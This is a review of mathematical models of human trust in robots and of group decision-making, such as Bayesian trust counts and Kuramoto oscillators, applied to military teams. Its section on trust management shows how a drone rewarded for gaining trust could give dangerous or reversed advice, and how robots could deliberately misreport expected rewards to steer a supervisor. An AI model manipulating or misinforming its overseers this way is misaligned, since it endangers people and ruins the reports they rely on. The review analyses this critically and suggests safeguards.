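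Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe how Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. Participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. Lee and Moray's simplest equations predicted trust from the plant's current efficiency and current faults alone, so trust would return to normal as soon as a fault disappeared. Their time-series model adds a memory:

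*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁[*P*(*t*) + φ₂*P*(*t* − 1)] + *A*₂[*F*(*t*) + φ₃*F*(*t* − 1)] + noise

*T*(*t*) is trust on trial *t*, *P* is the plant's efficiency (output divided by input) and *F* represents a fault. *A*₁ and *A*₂ set how strongly efficiency and faults affect trust, and the φs set how much of the previous trial carries over. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero and a fault lowers trust by 2 points. Trust is still 1.2 points lower one trial later than it would have been without the fault, 0.72 points lower after two trials and 0.43 points lower after three.

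Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model treats trust as a simple sum of these terms without justification, and that it requires a measure of performance and faults. These are easy to measure in a juice plant, but it is less obvious what number to enter for a scout robot that has reported an empty street.

Gao and Lee (2006) modeled trust together with self-confidence, which also affects whether an operator uses a machine. At each step, trust moves a fraction *s* of the way toward the operator's current belief about the automation's capability, and self-confidence moves the same fraction of the way toward the operator's current belief about their own capability under manual control. Trust minus self-confidence is the operator's preference for automation. This is an accumulator model, like the drift-diffusion model. Preference builds up over time, and the operator switches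 between manual and automatic control when it passes a threshold.

If an operator rates a truck's self-driving at 0.9 and their own driving at 0.6, their preference for self-driving is 0.3. Suppose *s* is 0.2, and a sensor fault cuts the truck's capability to 0.4, which the operator notices at once. The preference then moves toward −0.2, covering a fifth of the remaining distance at each step: 0.20, 0.12, 0.06, 0.00, −0.04. An operator who takes over when the preference falls below −0.1 does so at the eighth step, although the truck has driven worse than the operator since the first. After a repair, the preference needs four more steps to climb past 0.1, when the operator switches back to self-driving. In practice this could take longer, since an operator who is driving by hand may not see that the automation works again.

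Gao and Lee's model reproduced this kind of inertia, which earlier experiments had found in real operators. Gao and Lee acknowledged that the model still needed testing against a wider range of data.

### Trust as a count of successes and failures

With fixed coefficients, neither of these models accounts for how much experience a given level of trust is based on, whereas a Bayesian model does. If two squads trust a robot equally, both models predict that they will react identically to the same failure, even if one squad has used the robot twice and the other two hundred times.

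Let *q* be the robot's chance of succeeding at its next task. The person doesn't know *q*, so the model represents their opinion as a curve over its possible values, higher at the values the person thinks more likely. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose height is proportional to *q*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *q*)^(*b* − 1). Bayes's rule multiplies this curve by the probability of what the person has just seen, which is *q* for a success and 1 − *q* for a failure. A success therefore adds 1 to *a*, a failure adds 1 to *b*, and the curve remains a Beta distribution. The model takes the curve's average, *a*/(*a* + *b*), as the person's trust.

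Guo and Yang (2021) adapted the rule to people by adding one weight to *a* after each success and another to *b* after each failure. They fitted both weights to the individual. This departs from strict Bayesian reasoning, because a failure with a weight of 3 counts as three events. The following example uses a failure weight of 3, chosen for illustration.

| Experience | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
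| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Eight successes worth 1 each | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| One failure worth 3 | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Fifteen further successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

Trust returns to its old level when the ratio of *a* to *b* does, so the number of successes needed is the failure's weight divided by a success's weight, times the ratio *a*/*b* before the failure. Here that is 3 × 5 = 15. If failures and successes had equal weight, regaining 0.83 would still take five successes. Arithmetic alone, without any special sensitivity to bad news, therefore explains part of the familiar observation that trust is easier to lose than to win back.

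Giving failures extra weight also lowers trust permanently. If a robot succeeds 90 percent of the time and failures count triple, trust settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. By the standard of calibration, this person trusts the robot too little, but they may have a good reason if one failure does more harm than one success does good.

The more experience a person has with a robot, the less each new result changes their trust. After 80 successes from the same starting point, trust stands at 0.98, and a failure worth 3 lowers it only to 0.94. Thirteen such failures in a row would lower it to 0.67. This slow change makes sense if the robot's ability never changes, as Guo and Yang explicitly assume. It makes much less sense if the enemy has moved its vehicles into woodland, where the robot has always performed poorly. A person who keeps separate counts for open ground and woodland will notice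 the drop in performance sooner than one who keeps a single count for the whole machine.

Guo and Yang found that their model predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's on data from an earlier experiment. The model assumes that the person learns right away whether the machine succeeded, as participants in that experiment did. But a squad that avoids a house because a drone reported movement inside may never find out whether the drone was right.

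### Searching a hundred houses

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) tested the count in a military setting with 45 adults, whom they do not describe as soldiers. On a computer, each participant guided a soldier through 100 houses that might contain a threat. At each house, a drone recommended either going straight in or sending an armored robot first. Sending the robot took about ten seconds but kept the soldier safe, while meeting a threat without it reduced the soldier's health by 5 points. Participants could earn up to $10 extra for finishing quickly with a healthy soldier. They knew the drone was imperfect but not how imperfect, and after each house they used a slider to rate their trust in its advice.

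The model counted the advice as a success if following it at that house would have brought a better result than doing the opposite. Advice to send the armored robot was therefore a failure whenever the house was empty, even if the precaution was sensible. This scoring is harsh, but in the example Bhat and colleagues show, trust often fell after such failures and rose after successes.

With weights fitted to each person, the model's predictions had a typical error of 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 points on the slider. How good that is depends on how much people's ratings changed. Someone who rates a drone 70 after one house will often rate it near 70 after the next, so a rule that repeats the last rating might also predict well. Bhat and colleagues do not report how their model compares with such a rule.

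They then sorted the participants by average trust and by how well the model predicted them, and found three groups:

- "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that the model predicted well.
- "Disbelievers" had low trust that the model also predicted well.
- "Oscillators" had trust that changed rapidly and was harder to predict.

The group names imply more than the method can support. The Bayesian model also fits disbelievers, so they differ from Bayesian decision makers in their level of trust. Oscillators are the people the model fits poorly, perhaps for several different reasons. Disbelievers had expected less of automation before the task began, and oscillators reported more frustration than Bayesian decision makers afterward. Both findings are plausible, but the study split 45 people into three groups and compared them on many personality traits, so it is weak evidence for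 predicting how a particular recruit will react.

### Whether failures always weigh more

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, found that people differ in whether failures affect their trust more than successes do, so one model with an extra penalty for failures may not fit everyone in a platoon. Their 51 participants supervised simulated robots searching a square 50 kilometers wide for 30 survivors. Participants chose how far apart the robots should spread while also doing subtraction problems, and reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 points. The model used one set of coefficients when the search was going better than its own average and another when it was going worse.

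About a third of the participants were "pessimistic", losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly. Most, 59 percent, gained and lost trust at similar speeds. The remaining 8 percent, about four people, gained trust quickly and lost it slowly. Oddly, in the pessimistic group's equation, trust falls slightly when the search is going better than usual. The measure of performance may have missed whatever these people were reacting to. Basing the equation on two past levels of trust instead of one hardly changed its predictions for any participant, which favors the simpler models.

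Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, studied the same question in a simulation with no human participants. Each failure counts 1.5 times as much as a success in the simulation, but total losses of trust were 7 to 55 percent of total gains across five scenarios, because failures could be rare and the robots' messages also built trust.

Kalluri also ran a factorial experiment of 2,430 runs, with 30 runs for each combination of three levels each of robot reliability, transparency, communication and collaboration. Reliability accounted for 17 percent of the variation in trust, communication for 13 percent, transparency for 8 percent and collaboration for 7 percent, while about half came from the program's random events. These shares depend on Kalluri's equations and choice of ranges. When Kalluri compared eight of the program's correlations with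 a published summary of experiments on people, four fell within the expected range.

In one scenario, simulated people's average trust in robots with 40 percent reliability rose from 70 to 73 out of 100. In another, average trust in robots with 90 percent reliability rose from 20 to 38. Kalluri concludes from the final scores that trust can fail to match performance, but trust rose by 18 points with the reliable robots and only 3 with the unreliable ones. Even the 3-point rise is striking, because those robots usually failed. In the Bayesian model with failures counted triple, trust in a robot that succeeds 40 percent of the time would fall toward 0.18. Only an experiment with people could show which prediction is closer.

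### Averaging one's own judgment with a machine's

Reliance, unlike the attitude recorded by a slider, can be measured by how far a person moves toward a machine's advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that this movement follows a simple pattern. Its 89 participants, about half of them students, estimated the shares of blue and orange in a patch of moving dots. They gave an estimate, saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate and then learned the answer. A person who first says 50 percent, sees a recommendation of 56 and settles on 53 has moved half the way, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.5.

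The recommendations were accurate at first, then poor, then accurate again. The errors below are in percentage points.

| | Accurate advice | Poor advice | Accurate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the person's first estimate | 3.06 | 2.91 | 2.75 |
| Error of the recommendation | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0.75 |
| Error of the person's second estimate | 1.58 | 2.75 | 1.79 |
| Average weight of advice | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
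| Most accurate weight (rough calculation) | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

The last row is calculated rather than measured. It assumes that the two errors are independent, so the best average weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. Participants correctly gave the advice less weight when it got worse, and gave poor advice about the right weight. They gave good advice far too little weight, especially after they had seen it fail. Their reliance varied too little with the quality of the advice, so in Lee and See's terms it had low resolution.

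Love and colleagues also asked whether people treat surprising advice differently. When the machine's answer is far from their own, people might doubt the machine or doubt themselves. They might also follow an averaging rule, moving the same fraction of the way toward the machine's answer however far away it is. In the two accurate phases, averaging was the best description for 63 and 50 of the 89 participants. It was the best description in at least one of these phases for 77 people and in both for 36.

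Averaging is the best single description, but the data do not show that each person has a fixed strategy. If participants' results in the two phases were unrelated, about 35 people would fit the averaging rule in both by chance, which is almost exactly the number who did. "Averaging" is also a broad label, since it includes people who always adopt or always ignore the advice.

### Stating an opinion before delegating

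Each of these models assumes that asking people for their opinion only reveals it. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether being asked also changes what people do next. Their 192 online participants, 43 of them students at a graduate school for military officers, played image analysts and looked at 21 pictures that an AI had supposedly labeled. One group had to agree or disagree with each label, while the other only acknowledged it. After 5 to 35 seconds, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI. Humr and Canan counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate.

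People who had stated an opinion delegated slightly more often at six of the seven intervals. The largest gap was 5.2 percentage points, at 5 seconds, while at 20 seconds they delegated half a point less often. The average difference was 2.6 points. The AI was right only 48 percent of the time, which participants didn't know, so extra delegation had no benefit. If the effect is real, a confirmation step meant as a check on a machine could make operators more willing to hand decisions to it.

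Humr and Canan turned to quantum probability because their results differed from what the law of total probability predicts. At 5 seconds, 71 percent of the first group agreed with the AI, and 60 percent of those people delegated. Of the 29 percent who disagreed, 14 percent delegated, which brought the group's overall delegation rate to 46.4 percent. If people in the other group silently formed the same opinions, they should have delegated at the same rate, but only 41.2 percent did.

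Quantum models use the mathematics of quantum physics without assuming anything physical about the brain. They represent a person who has not stated an opinion as being in a combination of agreeing and disagreeing. Each route to delegation has an amplitude, and the model adds the amplitudes, then squares the total to get a probability. Squaring the total produces an extra "interference" term, which at 5 seconds equals 0.26 times the cosine of an angle. If the cosine is −0.2, the term is −0.052, which accounts for the missing 5.2 percentage points.

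However, the angle is a free parameter, so a suitable choice would have matched any gap of up to 26 points in either direction. The simplest quantum model also requires the rates of delegation after agreeing and after disagreeing to add up to 100 percent, but here they add up to about 74 percent. Humr and Canan therefore moved to larger models, ending with one that combines quantum and classical behavior and has five fitted parameters. They still had some difficulty fitting the shorter intervals.

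Simpler explanations, including chance, would also fit these data. The two conditions involved different people, and with roughly 290 ratings per group at each interval, the 5-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points. Humr and Canan give no significance test. If the effect is real, people who have just clicked "agree" may want to stay consistent, or may have looked at the picture more carefully. A classical model can represent the effect by giving the two groups different probabilities of moving from opinion to delegation. Humr and Canan fairly object that such a model can no longer be tested, but an angle chosen after seeing the data has the same weakness.

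Experiments besides this one also support quantum models. An exploratory study by Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2023), *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions*, found that a quantum model predicted people's changing ratings of an AI's reliability better than a classical one did. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* cites earlier experiments in which labeling a face "good" or "bad" changed whether people then chose to attack or withdraw. A more convincing test would fix the angle using some of the pictures and then predict the gap on the rest.

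### Robots that act on an estimate of trust

A robot with one of these models can plan around its user's likely reaction. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes such a robot, which decides when to ask for help. In the simulation, the robot picked objects off shelves while a supervisor watched and could interrupt. The robot did not observe the supervisor's trust directly, so it used its own successes, failures and requests for help to estimate the probability that trust was high. The model behind this estimate was fitted to the behavior of 33 college students.

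In that model's estimates, low trust stayed low after a success with an easy object but became high 64 percent of the time after a success with a hard one. Asking for help with a hard object seemed to restore trust 13 percent of the time, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

The robot's rule was to ask for help with a hard object unless it estimated the chance that its supervisor's trust was high at above 0.73. This threshold follows from the scoring, in which a success earned the team 3 points, a failure lost 4, an interruption earned nothing and a request for help earned 1. The robot succeeded with 75 percent of hard objects, so an uninterrupted attempt earned an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4, or 1.25 points. Supervisors let the robot go ahead 94 percent of the time when their trust was high and 43 percent when it was low, which reduces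 the average to 1.175 or 0.5375 points. Trying therefore has a higher expected score than asking when the chance of high trust exceeds (1 − 0.5375)/(1.175 − 0.5375), or about 0.73.

This calculation considers only the next object, but it gives the same threshold as the robot's planning method, which looked many steps ahead. The robot therefore asks for help mainly because a distrustful supervisor is likely to interrupt anyway, and hardly at all to build trust for later.

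In a second experiment, 18 people had a median score of 84 with this robot and 69 with one that ignored trust. The comparison robot never asked for help, because Mangalindan and colleagues had estimated that trying a hard object was worth 1.02 points on average and asking was worth 1. Since these values are so close, a better test would have included a robot that always asked for help with hard objects. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from estimating trust and how much came from asking for help.

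The drone in the house-search experiment also planned with a model of trust, but its scoring included a reward each time trust went up, in addition to penalties for injury and lost time. The reward was largest at the start of the mission and shrank toward the end, so that the drone would first win trust and later concentrate on the task.

### Trust management and manipulation

If a machine's scoring rewards it for being trusted, it can score higher by gaining trust it doesn't deserve, even if no designer intended this. Suppose one house in ten contains a threat, and the scoring deducts 12 points for an injury and 1 point for the time it takes to send the armored robot. Going straight in loses 1.2 points on average, so the drone should recommend the robot. But nine times out of ten the house will contain no threat, and the person will conclude that the robot was a waste of time. Advice to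 go straight in therefore raises trust 90 percent of the time, while advice to send the robot raises it only 10 percent of the time. If the drone expects the person to comply, any reward above 0.25 points for raising trust makes it recommend the more dangerous option.

In the model used by Bhat and colleagues' drone, a person with trust of 0.3 follows the drone's advice 30 percent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. In the short run, the drone is therefore more likely to get such a person to send the robot by recommending against it, which works 70 percent of the time. Bad advice lowers trust, so the trust reward discourages this early in a mission, but its effect weakens near the end. Bhat and colleagues do not say whether their drone ever behaved this way, and they call for other models of how people respond to advice.

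Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, partly answer the concern about manipulation, although they don't discuss it at length. They argue that a team should aim for enough trust for the task at hand, not as much as possible. When trust is too low, the robot can try to repair it, for instance with an explanation. When trust is too high, the robot should lower it by warning that a task may exceed its abilities. The team can also reduce the amount of trust it needs by giving a human more control. For example, an unreliable drone near civilians would hand control back to a human, while a slow rover mapping an empty building could carry on alone.

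This removes the incentive to raise trust without limit. However, nobody has tested the framework as a whole. Webb and Hunt draw on their own experiment, in which 22 people each worked with two robots. Changes in trust correlated with how closely a participant's movements matched those of the robot they used most, which might one day let a robot sense trust without asking. One participant, whose robots had stopped responding during a simulated gas leak, said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust," a complete loss that the Bayesian count cannot represent.

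Aiming for sufficient trust also doesn't specify how much trust is sufficient or how a robot may achieve it. If a mission requires trust of 0.8 and the robot is right 60 percent of the time, raising trust to 0.8 would produce overtrust. The target has to depend on the robot's performance, with a human taking over whatever the robot cannot be trusted to do. Even with a modest target, a robot could still reach it by slightly distorting its advice. A simple safeguard is to leave trust out of the score, as Mangalindan and colleagues did. Their robot used its estimate of trust only to decide when to ask for help, and the supervisor could see every request.

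## Mathematical models of decisions made by a group

A model of one operator's trust can help predict whether that operator will overrule a robot, but most military decisions involve several people and machines that react to one another. Two families of models describe such groups. The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as evidence building up until there is enough to act on, and researchers at Princeton University extended it so that teammates' choices also count as evidence. The Kuramoto model, which Australian defense scientists have applied to military command, describes only whether people's decision cycles stay synchronized, not what they decide.

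### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

Suppose a soldier has to judge whether a shape in a robot's camera image is a vehicle or a rock. In the drift-diffusion model, the evidence for one answer over the other, *x*, starts at zero and changes from moment to moment. Nedic, Tomlin and colleagues, in *A simple decision task in a social context*, write the simplest version as:

d*x* = *α* d*t* + *σ* d*W*

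The drift, *α*, is the average rate at which the evidence, *x*, moves toward one answer, and a clearer picture makes it move faster. The second term is random noise of strength *σ*, which can push the evidence either way. The soldier answers "vehicle" when *x* reaches a threshold *h*, and "rock" when it reaches −*h*.

A low threshold produces faster answers, but noise then carries the evidence to the wrong answer more often. Let *k* be drift times threshold divided by noise variance, or *αh*/*σ*². The chance of an error is 1/(1 + e^(2*k*)), and the average decision time is (*h*/*α*) × tanh *k*. Here *h*/*α* is the time the evidence would take to reach the threshold without noise, and tanh *k* rises from 0 toward 1 as *k* increases. The table assumes that *h*/*α* is 10 seconds at the middle threshold.

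| Threshold | *k* | Errors | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the middle value | 0.5 | 27% | 2.3 seconds |
| Middle value | 1 | 12% | 7.6 seconds |
| Twice the middle value | 2 | 1.8% | 19.3 seconds |

Halving the threshold from its middle value cuts the average decision time by about 70 percent but more than doubles the errors. If a better sensor doubles the drift while the threshold stays at its middle value, both fall, errors to 1.8 percent and the average time to 4.8 seconds. In this model, a force that needs to decide quickly gains more from a robot that sends better evidence than from an order to decide faster.

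Nedic and colleagues point out that the model is the continuous form of a statistical test that reaches a guaranteed accuracy with the fewest possible samples. Software that classifies noisy images therefore has to trade speed for accuracy just as people do, so the trade-off is not a human weakness.

Waiting for more evidence helps only if the evidence drifts toward the truth, and a good decoy makes it drift toward the wrong answer. At the middle threshold, a soldier looking at the decoy is wrong 88 percent of the time, and doubling the threshold raises this to 98 percent.

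### Counting teammates' choices as evidence

Nedic and colleagues tested how teammates influence one another. Volunteers from the Houston area lay in brain scanners and played games in all-human groups of five, repeatedly choosing between two buttons, A and B. Each game consisted of 150 choices, and every choice earned points that counted toward the player's pay. In some games, players saw only their own points. In others, they also saw the other four players' choices, points, or both.

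The Princeton model assumes that a player keeps a running estimate of what each button pays, *w*_A and *w*_B, and revises it after each press. Stewart, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Towards Human–Robot Teams*, give the chance of pressing A next as:

*P*(A) = 1/(1 + exp[−*μ*(*w*_A − *w*_B + *νu*)])

Here *μ* is how strongly the player favors the button that looks better. *u* is +1 if most teammates have just pressed A, −1 if most have pressed B, and 0 if they are evenly split, and *ν* is the weight the player gives to *u*. The formula has the same shape as the drift-diffusion error formula, and a majority for A works like extra drift toward A. With *μ* at 2.6 (fitted to players in one of the games) and *ν* at 0.5 (an invented value), a majority for A raises the chance of pressing A from 50 to 79 percent when both buttons look equally good.

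Seeing teammates' choices made players worse at an easy game. The best strategy was to press each button half the time, and players already tended toward that, but those who could see the others' choices strayed further from it. Stewart and colleagues proved that the model predicts this effect when a person watches four teammates who ignore them. They also calculated that the harm is greater with two teammates than with four or ten.

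The model predicts that the right teammates would help a person in a hard game. Players did best by always pressing A, but they had to get through a run of very low scores first, and few people playing alone did. Stewart and colleagues calculated how a person would play while watching four programmed teammates. Three of them pressed A 5, 50 and 95 percent of the time, so together they favored neither choice. The model predicted that the person would spend most of the game near the best strategy if the fourth pressed A 95 percent of the time, but would stay near an inferior one if the fourth pressed it 5 percent of the time. Tests of this prediction on people were still under way when the paper appeared.

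If the prediction holds, one robot in a team of five could determine what a human teammate does, whether or not the robot is right. The evidence for the model is too weak to justify designing such a robot. Nedic and colleagues reproduced each player's pattern of choices quite well, but they had used those same choices to estimate how much the player followed the majority. The best value of *μ* was also about 2.5 in the easy game and 11 in the hard one, so a designer could not reuse it for a new task.

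### Why people settle on inferior options

In the games, each button's reward depended on *y*, the share of the player's last 20 choices that were A, a rule hidden from the player. In a simple version that Stewart and colleagues analyze, A gives a reward of 0.6 − 0.5*y* and B gives *y*. A therefore gives more when the player has chosen it less than 40 percent of the time, and B gives more above 40 percent. A player who shifts toward the button with the larger reward settles around 40 percent, which psychologists call the matching point because the two rewards are equal there.

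At the matching point, the average reward is 0.40. Pressing A 53 percent of the time would raise it to 0.427, nearly 7 percent more. Players miss this because the points they have just received do not reflect how each press of A also makes later presses of B more valuable. The loss is much larger in the hard game, where the best strategy is far from the matching point.

Cao, Stewart and Leonard, in *Integrating human and robot decision-making dynamics with feedback*, apply this to a person supervising 20 robots that gather a resource. The supervisor takes the robots one at a time and tells each to explore or to collect where it is. The robot replies with the amount it expects to gather. In their example, the two jobs yield the same amount when seven robots are exploring, but the team gathers the most when ten are. They prove that a supervisor who repeats a choice unless the reported amount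 falls, and then switches, will end up with six to nine robots exploring and stay in that range.

Their remedy is for the robots to "manipulate their reported reward." The robots estimate whether the best allocation has more or fewer robots exploring than the current one. They then adjust their reports so that the two jobs appear equally rewarding at an allocation one robot closer to the best one, and repeat this until the supervisor has ten robots exploring. Working through the example shows that, at that point, a robot told to explore would report 23 percent more than it expected to gather, and a robot told to collect would report 16 percent less.

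Reporting false figures raises the same problem as a robot distorting its advice to gain trust. The figures lead the supervisor to a better allocation, but they would mislead anyone who used them for another purpose, such as deciding whether the site is worth holding. A supervisor who compared the reports with the actual haul would have good reason to stop believing them. The robots could instead report truthfully how each assignment would change the team's total, which the supervisor does not know. Cao and colleagues derived their method mathematically and did not test it on people.

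### Decision cycles as oscillators

People in a headquarters rarely work in sync. An intelligence officer may be interpreting a new report while the operations officer is issuing orders based on the previous one. The Kuramoto model, which a physicist developed for things that repeat in cycles, describes this mismatch. Researchers have also used it to model how audiences start clapping in rhythm.

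Kalloniatis, McLennan-Smith and Roberts (2020), in *Modelling distributed decision-making in Command and Control using stochastic network synchronisation*, match its terms to a headquarters as follows.

| In the model | In a headquarters |
|---|---|
| Phase, *θ* | How far someone has got through their current decision cycle, with 360 degrees for a complete cycle |
| Natural frequency, *ω* | How fast that person goes through the cycle when working alone |
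| Coupling, *K* | How strongly one person adjusts their cycle to another's |
| Network | Who exchanges information with whom, formally or informally |

The speed at which person *i* moves through the cycle is:

d*θ*ᵢ/d*t* = *ω*ᵢ − Σ *K* sin(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)

The sum covers everyone *i* exchanges information with. People slow down when they are ahead of a colleague and speed up when they are behind, and they adjust most when the two are a quarter of a cycle apart. Researchers measure the whole group's synchrony with an average that equals 1 when everyone is at the same point in the cycle and approaches 0 when people are scattered around it. A staff can score 1 and still make a bad decision, such as planning to attack the wrong village.

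### A slower human and a faster machine

Suppose an officer moves through the decision cycle at 1 radian a minute and a machine at 2. A full cycle is 6.28 radians, so alone the officer takes 6.3 minutes and the machine takes 3.1. Let the coupling, which is the most that either can change the other's speed, be 0.8 radians a minute.

If the officer and the machine both adjust, the gap between them, *φ*, grows at 1 − 1.6 sin *φ* radians a minute. It stops growing when sin *φ* reaches 0.625, at about 39 degrees. The two are then locked in a shared cycle of 4.2 minutes, with the officer about 27 seconds behind the machine. The drawback is that the machine is now a quarter slower than it would be alone.

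If the machine never adjusts, the gap grows at 1 − 0.8 sin *φ*. This rate never falls below 0.2, so the gap keeps growing, and the machine gains a full cycle on the officer every 10.5 minutes. The growth is uneven. For about 6 of those minutes the gap stays between an eighth and three-eighths of a cycle, so an observer could easily conclude that it had stabilised. To lock onto this machine, the officer would need a coupling of at least 1 and would have to decide twice as fast as usual indefinitely.

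Gallant, Roberts and Kalloniatis (2026), in *Stochastic Non-Linear Influence in Synchronisation Dynamics*, study how an outsider that never adjusts affects a group. In their simulations, 300 oscillators receive random, mostly weak nudges from an outside oscillator running at its own speed. The outsider can draw the group away from its natural pace if their speeds are not too different. If the outsider is too fast, it loses this influence and the group's members stay in step with each other. The model is intended to describe social influence, including in online communities, but the outsider could also represent an inflexible machine. By analogy, a staff attached to a very fast planning system might ignore it and keep working well together.

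### How large a team can stay in step

The coupling of 0.8 is invented. *Calibrating Coupling for Collaboration with Kuramoto* (Kalloniatis and McLennan-Smith, 2023) infers a realistic value from the size at which human teams stop coordinating well, which earlier authors put at five to eight members.

In a team of *N* people who all work with one another, everyone has *N* − 1 relationships. Kalloniatis and McLennan-Smith assume that the sender and the receiver both divide their attention among their relationships, so each link has a strength of *C*/(*N* − 1)², where *C* is a constant. Together, a member's links can change that member's speed by at most *C*/(*N* − 1). The team can keep a common speed only if this is enough for the member whose speed differs most from the average, by *ω*_max. The largest workable team therefore has about 1 + *C*/*ω*_max members. If *C* is seven times *ω*_max,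 the limit is eight members. In a team of nine, the links would supply only seven-eighths of the adjustment that this member needs.

Subordinates who deal only with their leader have one relationship each, so divided attention does less harm. Simulations that use the coupling from teams of eight predict a span of control (the number of subordinates one leader can manage) of 9 to 14. This count seems to include the leader, which would leave 8 to 13 subordinates.

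This is a weak test, because a wide range of predictions would agree with some published figure for the span of control. The lowest recommended maximum is five or six, while many twentieth-century studies found a median of ten and a maximum of 14. Kalloniatis and McLennan-Smith also calibrated this prediction at the top of their range. Starting from teams of five would give roughly six to nine if the two sizes stay in proportion. They also built a maximum team size into the model, choosing to weaken each link twice because weakening it once would have allowed teams of any size.

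The calibration covers what they call "pure" teams, which work without technical aids, and they note that such aids can make larger teams workable. Applying it to robots is therefore an inference and could be wrong, because a robot may take less of a squad leader's attention than a human subordinate if it reports only what matters, or more if it needs constant approvals.

Interpreting coupling as trust is also an inference. Coupling is the strength of an interaction, which makes it closer to reliance. A soldier ordered to keep pace with a robot is strongly coupled to it even if they distrust it. A squad leader who trusts a scout robot enough to leave it alone for twenty minutes is barely coupled to it. Coupling also stays fixed in the basic model, whereas a person's trust changes after successes and failures.

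### Checking the oscillator model against evidence

The most direct check used data from a headquarters whose staff followed a 24-hour routine. An earlier study had mapped who exchanged information with whom during routine business and in a crisis scenario. Kalloniatis and colleagues tuned the model until its simulated staff stayed in step on the routine network, as the real staff had. They then switched to the crisis network and added random jumps forward, because experienced people under time pressure tend to skip ahead in a decision. The simulated staff became more likely to fall out of step. Kalloniatis's slides in *Hybrid Human-Autonomous C2 systems* give the probability as 13 percent and attribute it to the crisis network's greater centralization.

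Nobody measured whether the real staff fell out of sync in a crisis. The result agrees with an existing theory that centralized organizations cope worse in crises, a validation the slides describe as "crude but such is the data."

The same slides add AI agents to the simulated headquarters, with humans modelled as slow oscillators that sometimes jump and AI agents as fast, smooth ones. Speeding up the documents and displays that the staff shared improved coordination up to a point. Kalloniatis got the best single run by doubling both their speed and the speed at which the system was driven, but the bad runs became worse. In the 2019 presentation *Modelling Multi-Domain C2 with network synchronisation*, Kalloniatis found instability when one side made too much of the effort to stay in step, much as the pair with the inflexible machine never locked. Kalloniatis states that this larger version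 of the model, which covers several military and civilian organizations, "has not yet been validated."

*C2 and the Kuramoto Model* (Dekker, 2017) describes a combat simulation in which eight infantry fighting vehicles tried to cross an area held by 40 enemy units while eight artillery units fired just ahead of the lead vehicle. The vehicles had to agree by radio on which of them was leading. If they disagreed, the shells could land too far ahead to help or fall on their own side. Dekker connected the 16 units in six ways and ran each arrangement 1,000 times. Networks that synchronized well in the Kuramoto model also produced more agreement about the leader (p < 0.01). An average of 4.42 vehicles got through in the two networks that a single break could split, compared with 5.46 in the other four.

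These results support using the model to compare communication networks, although they come from checking one simulation against another. They do not support the headquarters version. Dekker says this evidence does not apply to Kalloniatis's "quite different construct," in which phase is a position in the OODA loop. In Dekker's model, a difference in phase represents a conflict between two units' plans, and one unit's phase has no meaning on its own.

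### Two forces trying to stay ahead of each other

Boyd was interested in the OODA loop as a way to get ahead of an opponent, and later versions of the model include an opponent. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) simulates a Blue and a Red force. Members of each force try to stay in step with one another and a set amount ahead of the enemy in the loop. The model multiplies Blue's firepower by Blue's internal coordination and by (1 + sin Δ)/2, where Δ is Blue's lead over Red. Red's firepower depends on its own coordination and on (1 − sin Δ)/2.

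With a lead of 30 degrees, Blue's factor is 0.75 and Red's is 0.25. If both forces have equal weapons and perfect coordination, and the lead lasts throughout, Blue can defeat a Red force up to 1.7 times its size. With a lead of 90 degrees, Blue suffers no losses, though this result should not be taken literally. Ahern and colleagues built the value of a lead into the equations as an assumption. If one accepts it, the simulated battles can show how a lead trades off against numbers and weapons, but they cannot show that deciding first wins real battles.

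Even within the model, speed does not guarantee a lead. *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties* (McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues, 2022) shows that a steady lead is possible only if the two sides react to each other strongly enough relative to the difference in their speeds. Otherwise the faster side keeps lapping the slower one, and the equations treat the faster side as behind for part of every lap. This is probably a side effect of using a circle to represent decisions. McLennan-Smith and colleagues concede that validating such models, including their own, is a challenge.

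*Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues, 2020) simulates three groups, Blue, Red and Green. When Blue tried to stay too far ahead of Red, it let Green get ahead of Blue, although Green was not trying to lead anyone. The paper compares the three groups to NATO forces, Taliban insurgents and wider Afghan society after 2001.

### Failures between human and machine OODA loops

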